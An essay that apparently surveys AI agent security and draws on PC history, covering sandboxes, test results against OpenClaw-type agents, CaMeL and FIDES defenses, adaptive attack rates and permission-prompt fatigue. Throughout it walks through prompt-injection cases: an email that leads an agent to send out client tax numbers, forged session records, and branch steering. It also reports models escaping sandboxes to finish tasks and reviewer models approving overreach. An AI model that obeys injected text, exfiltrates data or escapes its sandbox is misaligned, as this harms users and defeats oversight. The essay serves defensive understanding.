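The design meets one of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, since the program it controls cannot rewrite the rules. The first step is the difficult one, because somebody has to know what the job requires. Complaints will probably push policies toward more access, as Lampson observed of permissions in general.

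MXC is available but not on by default. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes an agent that runs in the user's session and whose tool calls and code "can run" in containers. If a developer ignores MXC, as many desktop developers ignored AppContainer, the agent keeps the user's full authority.

MXC has better prospects than AppContainer had, for two reasons. First, companies can push for it even when developers don't. *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that administrators would "soon" be able to manage MXC containers through Intune, Microsoft's service for controlling company computers. Second, OpenClaw, one of the least restricted agents, is already involved. Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents* describes how OpenClaw's creator approached Microsoft, which then helped build a Windows version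 that uses MXC. AppContainer had no early partner among the desktop programs that most needed it.

In October, Microsoft also said it would "soon" give agents an identity that helps Windows distinguish their actions from their user's. Android has given every app its own identity since 2008.

### Sixteen attacks on OpenClaw and its relatives

People who run OpenClaw on their own computers have to set up most of their own protection. Pirch and colleagues tested how OpenClaw and three similar agents held up, mostly with default settings. They chose the most popular project of each of four types:

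- OpenClaw is the original, built to do as much as possible.
- IronClaw is a rewrite that puts security first and runs many of its tools in small sandboxes.
- Nanobot has a core loop of fewer than 6,000 lines of code. Its sandbox is off by default, but the team turned it on, as the project recommends.
- NemoClaw, from the chipmaker Nvidia, runs a complete copy of OpenClaw inside a container with a network filter.

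Each agent had its own virtual machine, which the team reset to a clean copy before every test. The attacker had no direct access to the machine but could send the agent messages or supply a malicious skill. In one attack, a user told the agent a secret and a second user asked for it. In another, the attacker told the agent to rewrite part of its own code. A monitor attached to the Linux kernel recorded what happened, so the team did not have to rely on the agent's description. An attack counted as a success if it worked at least once in three tries.

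The table groups the 16 attacks by target and gives the number that succeeded.

| Target | Attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running injected or downloaded commands | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Other users' and skills' data | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| The computer and the agent's own files | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Messages and web access | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Logs | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
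| **Total** | **16** | **16** | **7** | **7** | **11** |

Four of the attacks did not apply to IronClaw and one did not apply to Nanobot, so their totals look slightly better than they should.

The third row is good evidence for sandboxes. The three agents with a sandbox blocked 13 of 15 attempts on the computer and the agent's files, while OpenClaw blocked none. NemoClaw's container protected the machine fairly well, but all five attacks on other users' and skills' data worked because that data was inside the container with the attacker.

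OpenClaw explained in a post on its security record that it built the agent for "one trusted person per agent", so anyone who shares it with strangers also gives them access to its tools. Eleven of the 16 attacks came from someone who could message the agent, and these matter less to a person who uses it alone. But an attack can sometimes come through a web page or file instead. In one test, the team hid a command in a file, and three of the four agents ran it after reading the file.

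The choice of model matters too. The main tests used Qwen3.5, an open model. When the team repeated them on OpenClaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 attacks worked. Pirch and colleagues conclude that the model makes little difference to a substantial part of the attacks. That seems right for IronClaw, where 6 of 7 still worked, but too strong for OpenClaw. However, to save money, the team did not adjust the attacks to the new model, as a determined attacker would have.

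Pirch and colleagues think that ordinary operating-system techniques could remove many of these weaknesses. Agents could adopt sandboxes and network filters almost unchanged, while other techniques need some adaptation. Each skill could have its own permissions, so that a weather skill could not read email, and each tool could receive only the part of the context it needs. The runtime could keep logs that the agent can add to but not erase. Combining the protections that the four projects already have would make all of them safer without new research. However, the team knows of no reliable fix for the mixing of instructions and data in the model's context.

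Counts of reported flaws are a poorer guide to OpenClaw's security than these tests. Pirch and colleagues cite more than 100 OpenClaw entries, five of them critical, in CVE, the public catalog of known software flaws, by late April 2026. OpenClaw itself counted 1,309 reports from January 10 to April 30. It published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, including 95 of the 109 that GitHub listed as critical.

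Many of those reports were probably worthless, because finding flaws in such a famous project helped researchers' careers. But the maintainers decide which reports are invalid, and they reject complaints that the agent runs commands, because it is supposed to. So full user authority, the most serious weakness of an unsandboxed agent, does not count as a flaw. The same applies to the audit in ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 flaws, two of them of high severity and none critical, and OpenClaw fixed all those that needed action. The fixes make OpenClaw better at enforcing the limits it has, but they do not turn on the sandbox.

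### A wall around the agent, and few walls inside

NemoClaw's results illustrate a distinction central to Li and colleagues' work, between walls around an agent and walls inside it. A sandbox surrounds the whole agent and limits what it can do to the computer. An operating system also has internal walls that separate programs from each other and from the kernel, but agents have very few of these.

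To find out how few operating-system mechanisms have counterparts in AI agents, Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks, covering files, memory, networking, user identities, logs and much else. They looked for each one's counterpart in agents' documentation, source code and the research literature.

- 11 work in essentially the same way in agents.
- 26 exist in agents, but the protection depends on the model's cooperation or on a check that the agent can avoid by another route, as with Gemini CLI's file tool.
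- 14 exist but behave differently. For example, an operating system can resume a paused program exactly where it stopped, while an agent that resumes a session only gets the old text back.
- 65 are missing.

Only 4 of the 11 that match are protections, and all 4 belong to the outer wall.

Most of these verdicts come from reading and argument, so Li and colleagues also ran thirteen experiments that tested 25 of the mechanisms in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They ran every agent in a fresh container with the same OpenAI model. In some runs they replaced the model with a script that issued fixed tool calls, which showed what the runtime would allow whatever the model did. In others the model chose its own calls, and they repeated each of those tests five times. The results matched the analysis for 16 mechanisms, made it more precise for 7 and changed the verdict for 2, from missing to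 present but weak.

An agent can start helpers, called *sub-agents*, to do parts of a job. In all 45 runs of one experiment, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could. A sub-agent that only has to summarize web pages therefore gets the same authority as the agent that edits the user's files. In 2008, by contrast, Chromium's designers gave almost no authority to the part of the browser that reads web pages.

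In another experiment, the researchers added a forged entry to the saved record of an earlier conversation. Each of the three agents loaded it as a message from the user in all eight of its runs. An attacker would first need to change the record. But Claude Code and Codex could rewrite their own records in the mode without approvals, so an agent that had been tricked once might leave instructions for its next session.

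The number 65 overstates the danger, because the list gives a missing debugger the same weight as a missing boundary between trusted and untrusted text, and many agents can do without the debugger. Li and colleagues reached 84 of the 116 verdicts by analysis alone. Their experiments covered only three products and one model, and always ran the agents without a person present. Still, 2 changes in 25 tests is a low rate, and the finding that agents lack internal boundaries would hold even after many more changes.

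Browsers went through the same two steps, and Chrome added walls between websites ten years after its outer wall. Inner walls for agents may also take years. They could be harder to build than a browser's, because websites arrive separately and a browser can keep them apart, while an agent often needs to combine text from several sources to do its job.

A sandbox on the host computer has limits too. Li and colleagues rate such a sandbox as meeting all three of Anderson's requirements, and rules written into the model's prompt as meeting none. But Anderson's third requirement was that the entire monitor be small enough to test completely, and Li and colleagues asked only whether someone could check the sandbox's policy in advance. Bubblewrap, one such sandbox, depends on the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code, far more than the system that Anderson thought too large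 to verify in 1972.

Flaws in a sandbox are more serious when the program inside looks for them. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task. Capable models have also broken out of ordinary virtual machines.

The history of PCs can help predict when agents will have sandboxes by default, but it is a worse guide to whether those sandboxes will contain them. A malicious PC program could normally use only the escapes its author had already found, while a capable agent can search for new ones as it works. The two questions therefore need separate forecasts, and a sandbox strong enough for one generation of models may be too weak for the next.

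## Why isolation does not stop prompt injection

Even a sandbox that no model could escape would do little to stop prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need the agent to escape. This is the best reason to doubt the comparison with PCs. Browsers and phones reduced the harm from bad programs by limiting what each program could reach, but an agent can do serious harm with only the access its user meant it to have.

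### An email that breaks no rules

Suppose an accountant runs an agent in a well-built sandbox. The agent can read and send mail through the firm's mail server and open files in one folder of client documents, but it can reach nothing else. The accountant asks it to summarize the unread mail.

1. The agent fetches the messages. The sandbox allows this because the mail server is on its list.
2. One message, disguised as a note from a supplier, tells the assistant to forward the list of client tax numbers to an outside address. The runtime adds the message to the context along with the others.
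3. The model follows the instruction and produces a call that opens the list. The file is in the permitted folder, so the sandbox allows that too.
4. The model produces another call, which mails the list to the outside address through the permitted server.
5. The accountant receives a normal-looking summary of the morning's mail.

The accountant might want any of these actions on another day. Anderson's reference monitor would check its table, find that the agent may open the file and send mail, and allow the calls. The agent is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The only thing wrong with the email is who asked for it, and the table doesn't record that.

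Narrower permissions help up to a point. The accountant could block mail to unfamiliar addresses, but then the agent couldn't answer a new client. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes the same problem with Progent, a defense that permits only the tool calls on an approved list. If a contact called Lily is on the list, an attack that uses her name gets through, but if she isn't, legitimate tasks fail.

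Microsoft 365 Copilot has had this weakness. A flaw called EchoLeak let attackers use a crafted email to extract confidential data without the victim clicking on anything, according to Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026).

### One stream of text

A PC keeps programs and data in the same memory, but the processor runs only the bytes it reaches by following a program's instructions. Displaying a photo doesn't normally make it run the photo's bytes. Since the mid-2000s, ordinary PCs have also been able to mark blocks of memory as data. If a bug makes the processor try to run bytes in a marked block, the hardware stops the program, whatever those bytes contain. The page table stores these marks and also keeps programs out of each other's memory, as Lin, Pao and colleagues explain in *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026).

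A language model has no such mark. The runtime turns the whole context into one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and the model runs the same computation over all of them. Special markers show where the user's message ends and a tool's result begins, and training teaches the model to give the user's words more weight. But this is a learned tendency, and a cleverly worded email can overcome it.

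Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which an attacker types part of a database command into a web form and a careless website pastes it into its own command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the database a command with blanks and supplying the values separately, so that the database never treats a value as a command. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, writes that nobody knows a reliable way to do the same with a language model.

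An assistant's job also makes it harder to separate instructions from data. Ordinary email is full of instructions, such as a client's request for an invoice by Friday, and a good assistant has to understand them. Whether it should act on them depends on what its user wants, which it can't determine from the text alone.

### A plan that the email cannot change

In Second Thoughts, Newman argues that the situation today differs from 1995 because nobody knows how to make AI systems secure by design "even in principle". That still seems true of the model, but an agent also has a runtime, which is ordinary software that can enforce rules.

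*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the agent's work between two models. A *privileged* model has the tools but is never given untrusted text, which goes to a *quarantined* model that has no tools. The privileged model can have an email summarized and the summary displayed, but it receives only a label for the summary, not the text.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on this idea. Willison's example is a request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

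1. The privileged model reads the request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language, which finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it. This program is the plan, and nothing in the notes can add a step to it.
2. An *interpreter*, the ordinary software that runs the program, fetches the notes. It tags them with where they came from and who may read them.
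3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns an address. The interpreter tags the address as derived from the notes.
4. Before sending, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a small piece of ordinary code. The policy looks at the tags on the document and the address, then allows or denies the call. If the address isn't a trusted one, it can ask the user.

The check is *deterministic*, meaning that the same call with the same tags always gets the same answer, however persuasive the notes are.

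The tags are necessary because a fixed plan doesn't protect the data it uses. An attacker who can edit the notes can't make the agent send a second email, but can replace Bob's address with another one. Willison's original design would have sent the document to the new address. In CaMeL, the address has a tag showing that it came from the notes, so the policy can block the email.

CaMeL would turn the accountant's request into a plan that reads and summarizes the mail, with no step that opens client files or sends anything. It would not stop the hostile message from distorting the summary and misleading the accountant, for instance by making a fake invoice look urgent.

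*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked security proof for an example agent of this type. With tags in place, the agent remains secure even if an attacker completely controls the quarantined model. The proof covers only one plan, but an agent writes a new plan for each request. Still, the proof is hard to reconcile with the phrase "even in principle".

Newman anticipated part of this answer in a footnote to the same essay, conceding that some designs work but saying that they either seriously restrict what agents can do or only make attacks harder. Some designers agree about the restriction. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes patterns from 11 researchers that secure agents by preventing them from solving arbitrary tasks. So the disagreement is mostly about how much usefulness people must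 give up. Windows NT also involved a tradeoff, since it needed more memory and was less compatible with existing software.

### What the guarantee costs

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL's original results showed that it stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and office work, and kept task performance comparable.

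Later measurements of CaMeL's task completion were much lower. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for Progent. *Agent-Sentry* reports a similar completion rate of 31 percent, with 99.3 percent of attacks blocked and an average run time of almost 27 seconds.

Part of CaMeL's security came from the agent often stopping early, which made it hard to hijack. *MetaPermit* (2026) counted 5,581 attack runs in which CaMeL stayed safe but failed to do the user's job. In 4,706 of them, the agent stopped after at most two tool calls, often returning something like the raw contents of a bill.

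These three works all present rival defenses, so their researchers had more reason to tune their own systems than CaMeL. *SecureClaw* ran CaMeL through an adapter, and *MetaPermit* used one model that didn't reliably produce the programs CaMeL needs. CaMeL's true performance loss is probably somewhere between the original figures and these. The loss also depends on how much of the design is enabled. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, enabling the policy checks halved the number CaMeL completed, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026).

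This kind of isolation is harder when an agent works by looking at a screen and clicking, because the planner must write the whole program without seeing the screen. It has to prepare for every cookie banner and login page that might appear. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) that such plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. Their version kept at most 57 percent of the performance of frontier models. It also remained vulnerable to what they call *branch steering*. For example, an advertisement disguised as a cookie banner can lead the agent down a branch that the planner wrote for real ones. They add that these designs work poorly when the steps of the job are in untrusted text, as when a user asks an agent to follow the setup guide on a website.

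Combining several protected agents creates another security hole. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on three agents and asked the main one to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction to email them to an outsider. The main agent never acted on that text, but it pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a plan that included the extra email.

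The team fixed this by giving agents one channel for instructions and another for data, much as programmers fixed SQL injection. In their tests, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent succeeded with CaMeL in each agent, and none succeeded with the separate channels. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the drop was modest for the strongest models. If that trend holds, secure designs will hinder agents less as models improve, even if the models remain easy to fool.

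### From research to products

Microsoft has gone furthest in bringing this approach to public products. In May, its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that developers could turn on a related system called FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. It lets the model choose each step instead of requiring a complete plan in advance, and it checks the labels before a tool runs.

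Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports on a public website. One report contains an instruction to open a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment. If the model follows this instruction, the agent is allowed to open the file, but the file is labeled private, so everything the agent does afterward counts as private too. When the agent tries to post the comment, FIDES blocks the call because the comment page is public.

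Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental support in GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, which users must turn on, and optional labels in GitHub's own MCP server. The command-line version doesn't yet cover all tools or other MCP servers. In the Agent Framework, FIDES treats a tool as trusted and public if its developer forgets to label it, which is the less safe default. About a year after CaMeL appeared, FIDES is available to developers who look for it but is still some way from being the default.

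A year is quick by the standards of PC security. But these designs break things that people already do with the product, which is the same problem that kept Microsoft from locking down Windows 95. Labels can remove permission prompts, as Claude Code's sandbox did, but they also block tasks that an unprotected agent would have finished.

### One attempt or two hundred

Most companies have relied instead on training models to ignore injected instructions. This has worked well against fixed attacks, which attackers write in advance and use unchanged. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that such attacks had stopped succeeding on new frontier models by mid-2025.

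Researchers then switched to *adaptive* attacks, in which the attacker studies each failure, rewrites the injection and tries again. In late 2025 these got past twelve well-known defenses, raising the success rate from almost zero to more than 90 percent. Models improved again, and by the fall of 2026 fewer than 1 percent of the attacks collected from a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Anthropic reported in June that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark.

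Kurakin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, responded with a stronger attacker made up of 16 agents that share notes on what has worked and get up to 20 tries each. In each of 100 scenarios, the target model does a routine job, such as booking a tutoring session, and the agents plant text in the last tool result. They succeed if the model makes a specific unrelated tool call, such as recording a blood pressure reading, with the right values. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which they succeeded.

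| Target | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |

Newer models resist prompt injection much better, although Argon isn't a Flash model, so its size may explain part of the last improvement. But an unchanged model becomes less safe as attackers get better models. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted most attacks by a copy of itself but few attacks by Argon. Attacks on three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, succeeded within 150 tries in at least 95 percent of scenarios, which is a problem for people who run agents like OpenClaw on such models.

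These figures overstate the danger in some ways. The team turned off the defenses that Google puts around its models and used harmless goals, so a model trained to detect theft had less to detect. Few real attackers would get so much feedback from a victim. However, an attacker can buy the same product, practice on it privately and send the finished message once.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) compared single and repeated attempts using injections, most of which a browser agent had encountered on real websites. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for 2.05 percent of them as written and 30.66 percent when the attacker could revise each one up to 64 times. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 0.49 percent and 65.23 percent. GPT-5.5 looked safer on one attempt but was far weaker under repeated attack, so single-attempt scores can't reliably rank models.

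The success of prompt injection also depends on the setting. According to VentureBeat, when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a screen, 17.8 percent of single attempts worked. Within 200 attempts, at least one worked in 78.6 percent of cases, or 57.1 percent with safeguards on. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance, the success rate would have reached 86 percent after ten attempts. Some tasks must therefore have been much harder to attack than others, which the average does not show.

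Companies' headline figures are therefore hard to interpret. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the score OpenAI gave the model in October for defending against instructions hidden in outside content. If the 97.13 percent describes single attempts, attackers who keep trying would succeed considerably more often than 2.87 percent of the time. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Claude Code in which no attack worked in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. A researcher then designed an attack for Claude Code that worked 60 to 80 percent of the time in a small sample.

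### Is rare good enough?

Companies that rely on training and filters don't promise to eliminate prompt injection. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* says the company expects no single defense to solve the problem entirely. Google plans to combine several defenses, including training models to resist attacks, using separate models to detect malicious text, and setting limits in the surrounding system, to make each attack harder and more expensive. A Google security director quoted by Newman hoped to reach a point where the everyday user doesn't worry about it much.

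Email spam is a good precedent for limiting prompt injection. Nobody found a way to make spam impossible, but filters made it a minor nuisance for most people by updating constantly as spammers changed tactics. Like spammers, people who attack agents have to find victims and turn access into money, and they may give up if most attempts fail. Defenders can also automate the search for attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find injections that work, so that the company can train its products against them before release.

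Willison replies that in security "99% is a failing grade", because attackers will look for the 1 percent that works. They don't need to retry on the same person, because an injection that works once in a thousand times would succeed about a thousand times if sent to a million inboxes that agents read. An injection that gets past the model can also act immediately with the user's authority, while spam that gets past a filter still has to fool a person.

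Filters also flag harmless pages. The small detector that Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained flagged between 1.35 and 7.4 percent of them, depending on the format. At those rates, an agent that reads 50 harmless pages a day would average between 0.7 and 3.7 false alarms a day. Some models in their tests could identify an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection while doing a task.

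Which side is right depends mostly on what the agent can do. If it can only draft replies for someone to check, one failure in several thousand messages is tolerable. If it can pay invoices or publish files, I would not accept the failure rate we accept from spam filters, and neither should a company that has to cover the losses.

Defenses that run outside the model have also held up better in tests than those that rely on the model to protect itself. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets. Every defense that relied on the model eventually failed. A check in ordinary code, which examined each answer before delivery, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Finding a secret in an answer is easier than judging whether an email should be sent, but Progent, another defense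 outside the model, has held up on more varied tasks. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), 4.2 percent of standard attacks and 2.6 percent of adaptive ones succeeded against it. That test used only one handmade style of adaptive attack, so a stronger attacker might succeed more often.

### The precedent of memory corruption

PCs had a similar failure. In a memory-corruption attack, an attacker sends a program more data than it has set aside room for, and the excess overwrites nearby memory. By choosing the bytes carefully, the attacker can get the processor to run that data as instructions. The Morris worm spread this way in 1988, and attackers still exploit such bugs.

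In 2004, Windows XP began marking memory as data, which blocked the simplest form of code injection. Attackers responded by stitching together fragments of code that the program already contained and was allowed to run. Branch steering is similar because it uses steps that the planner has already approved. To counter code reuse, defenders developed *control-flow integrity*, which confines a program to the paths that its policy allows. Peters-Gill and colleagues use the same term for how CaMeL restricts an agent's tool calls.

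Each defense made attacks harder without ending them. As late as 2018, memory errors accounted for about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities Microsoft fixed each year. The larger improvement came from programming languages, such as Rust, that prevent most of these errors. As Google wrote more of Android's new code in such languages, memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. Safe languages had existed for decades, but developers had avoided them in system software, partly because programs written in them ran more slowly and partly because so much existing code was in C and C++.

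Prompt injection could follow a similar course, with years of partial fixes before safer designs become practical enough to adopt. Companies replace their models every few months, so an improvement can reach users much faster than a rewritten operating system could. But prompt injection is harder to fix than a memory bug, which a programmer can usually remove by correcting the faulty lines of code. A model has no such lines to correct, and retraining it against one attack doesn't guarantee that it will resist the next.

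## Permission prompts and why users stop reading them

Since a model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from other people's, an obvious safeguard is to require the user's approval before it acts. The hostile email that made the accountant's agent send out client tax numbers would have failed if the agent had first displayed "Send this list to this address?" and the accountant had read it. PCs and phones have relied on such prompts for about twenty years, and there is good data on how many people read them.

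### What Vista asked, and how often

Vista's User Account Control (UAC) works like this:

1. When an administrator logs in, Windows issues two security tokens, one with ordinary rights and one with full administrator rights.
2. Programs start with the ordinary token.
3. When a program needs more, for instance to install software, Windows switches to a separate "secure desktop" and displays a prompt there. Malicious software can't put up a look-alike on that desktop.
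4. The user approves or refuses. Someone with an ordinary account has to enter an administrator's password instead, so a parent can decide what a child installs.

The secure desktop made the prompt hard to fake, but it didn't make users read it. In October 2008 Fathi, the Microsoft vice president in charge of the core of Windows, published the company's counts in *User Account Control*. During Vista's first months, half of all sessions included at least one prompt, and 775,312 different programs triggered them. Windows itself accounted for about 40 percent of prompts. People who downloaded a program with Internet Explorer often got a browser warning and then a UAC prompt for the same action.

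Vista users approved 89 percent of permission prompts, and 91 percent after the first service pack. Most prompts came from legitimate software that the user had just started, so those rates don't prove carelessness. A lab study gave stronger evidence of it, because only 13 percent of participants could say specifically why they were seeing a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one.

UAC worked much better on developers. Customers complained about programs that triggered prompts, which gave software companies a reason to stop requiring administrator rights. By August 2008, the number of programs triggering prompts had fallen to 168,149, and the share of sessions with a prompt had fallen to a third. Part of the drop in the share of sessions came from PCs getting older, since people install most of their software when a machine is new.

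Vista's UAC could only be on or off, according to Microsoft's *What's New in User Account Control*. Windows 7 added settings in between and merged duplicate prompts. By default, it asked only when a program tried to change the computer, and no longer when users changed Windows settings themselves, according to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*. The company promised 29 percent fewer prompts. But researchers soon showed that malware could silently get administrator rights through the Windows components that no longer triggered a prompt.

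Microsoft also rewrote the prompts, and 83 percent of participants in its tests could then explain why one had appeared. The better wording probably helped, but the participants hadn't yet seen the new prompts hundreds of times.

### Android's list of permissions

Early Android phones showed a permission prompt only once, before installing an app. The prompt listed everything the app requested permission to do, such as read contacts or send text messages, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether anyone used the list.

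The researchers first surveyed 308 Android users, of whom 17.5 percent said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. People tend to exaggerate their caution, so the researchers also watched 25 others install a coupon app on their own phones. They hid their interest in security and afterward asked what had been on the page that listed the permissions. Of the 24 people in the final count, 4 had looked at the list, 10 knew about it but hadn't looked, and 10 had never noticed it.

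Three of the people who knew about the permission list said they had stopped reading it. About 90 percent of apps displayed a permission warning, so a warning did little to help users tell whether an app was dangerous.

Few people understood the permissions either. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents answered three questions about them correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong one, though about half the answers were at least partly right. Still, almost a third of those asked thought that permission to place phone calls let an app charge their credit card.

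The lists did some good. A fifth of the lab participants could describe a time permissions had made them cancel an installation, and Felt and colleagues suggested that this minority could warn everyone else through app reviews. That wouldn't work for most agent prompts, because each one concerns a single action on one person's computer and nobody else will see it.

Android 6.0, released in October 2015, moved requests for the more sensitive permissions from installation to the moment of use. Someone who taps the camera button in a chat app now sees a request for camera access, knows the reason for it, and can refuse and still use the app. Android 11 added one-time permissions in 2020. It also began withdrawing permissions from apps that people had stopped opening, which protects users who never read the prompts.

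Phones can ask for permission at the moment of use because a chat app needs to ask for the camera only once. An agent puts together new actions all day, so it would have to keep asking.

### What an agent's prompt shows

A coding agent's permission prompt usually shows the exact command to be run. The user can allow it once, allow all similar commands from then on, or refuse. A typical command is `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in ".tmp" in the current folder and its subfolders. Anthropic gives this as an example of a command an office worker shouldn't have to judge.

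OpenClaw's permission prompt highlights the programs inside a longer command so that a deletion stands out. It can also forward the request to a chat app, and on iMessage users can approve it with a "Like" reaction. But the project concedes that prompts arrive faster than anyone can read them, and that users turn them off after a few minutes.

Anthropic's figures from earlier in 2026 showed that users of Claude Code approved about 93 percent of its prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) gives a figure of 97 percent. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. People probably read plans because they describe the user's own project in ordinary language and come up far less often than commands.

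Many users set their agents to skip some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that automatically approved some shell commands. Many of these rules covered everything run through Python, which can do almost anything the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found a settings file that always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with no restrictions.

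To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers who thought they were joining an ordinary coding study. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

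The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also used the result to justify making an automated replacement for prompts the default. But neither fact easily explains the decline within sessions, which matches what Android users said about themselves.

### A second model reads the requests

Sandboxes remove most permission prompts. Anthropic's sandbox reduced them by 84 percent, and in a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use of Codex, 9,280 of every 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have required a prompt to the user. Since April 2026, Codex has been able to send these requests to a second model instead. In the snapshot, the second model approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals, so the user had to handle only 3 requests.

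Claude Code has a similar feature called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it handles an action:

1. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no review.
2. For most other actions, a reviewing model makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans toward blocking.
3. If the quick check objects, the model reasons through the case. It compares the action with more than twenty rules and with what the user asked for.
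4. If it still objects, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

The reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. Text on a hostile web page therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, and a hijacked agent can't use its explanations to persuade the reviewer.

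The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, though with so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In the cases it missed, the reviewer usually recognized the danger but too readily assumed that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might take a request to clean up a code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

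In the experiment with the testers, the reviewer model blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it let through, so having a tired human check the commands the model allowed would have helped very little.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. As with the sandbox, there were both safety and commercial reasons for the change. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

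Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that the reviewer is better than constant prompts but worries about the remaining 11 percent. In Willison's example, a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a particular tool before running the tests. The tool is malicious, but the command looks like routine setup to a reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that their testers sometimes misled the Codex reviewer, and that the reviewer is never shown what happens inside the sandbox.

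Both the prompt and the reviewer also depend on the user giving safe instructions. In a February 2026 security exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a block of instructions to paste into Claude Code. One setup step was to read a file of cloud passwords and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, it didn't look suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only fixed limits would have helped, such as blocking the network connection or storing the passwords where Claude couldn't read them.

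### How soon someone approves the wrong action

Suppose an agent makes *n* requests a day, a share *h* of them are harmful, and the reviewer approves a share *a* of the harmful ones. The reviewer will first approve a harmful request after an average of 1 / (*n* × *h* × *a*) days.

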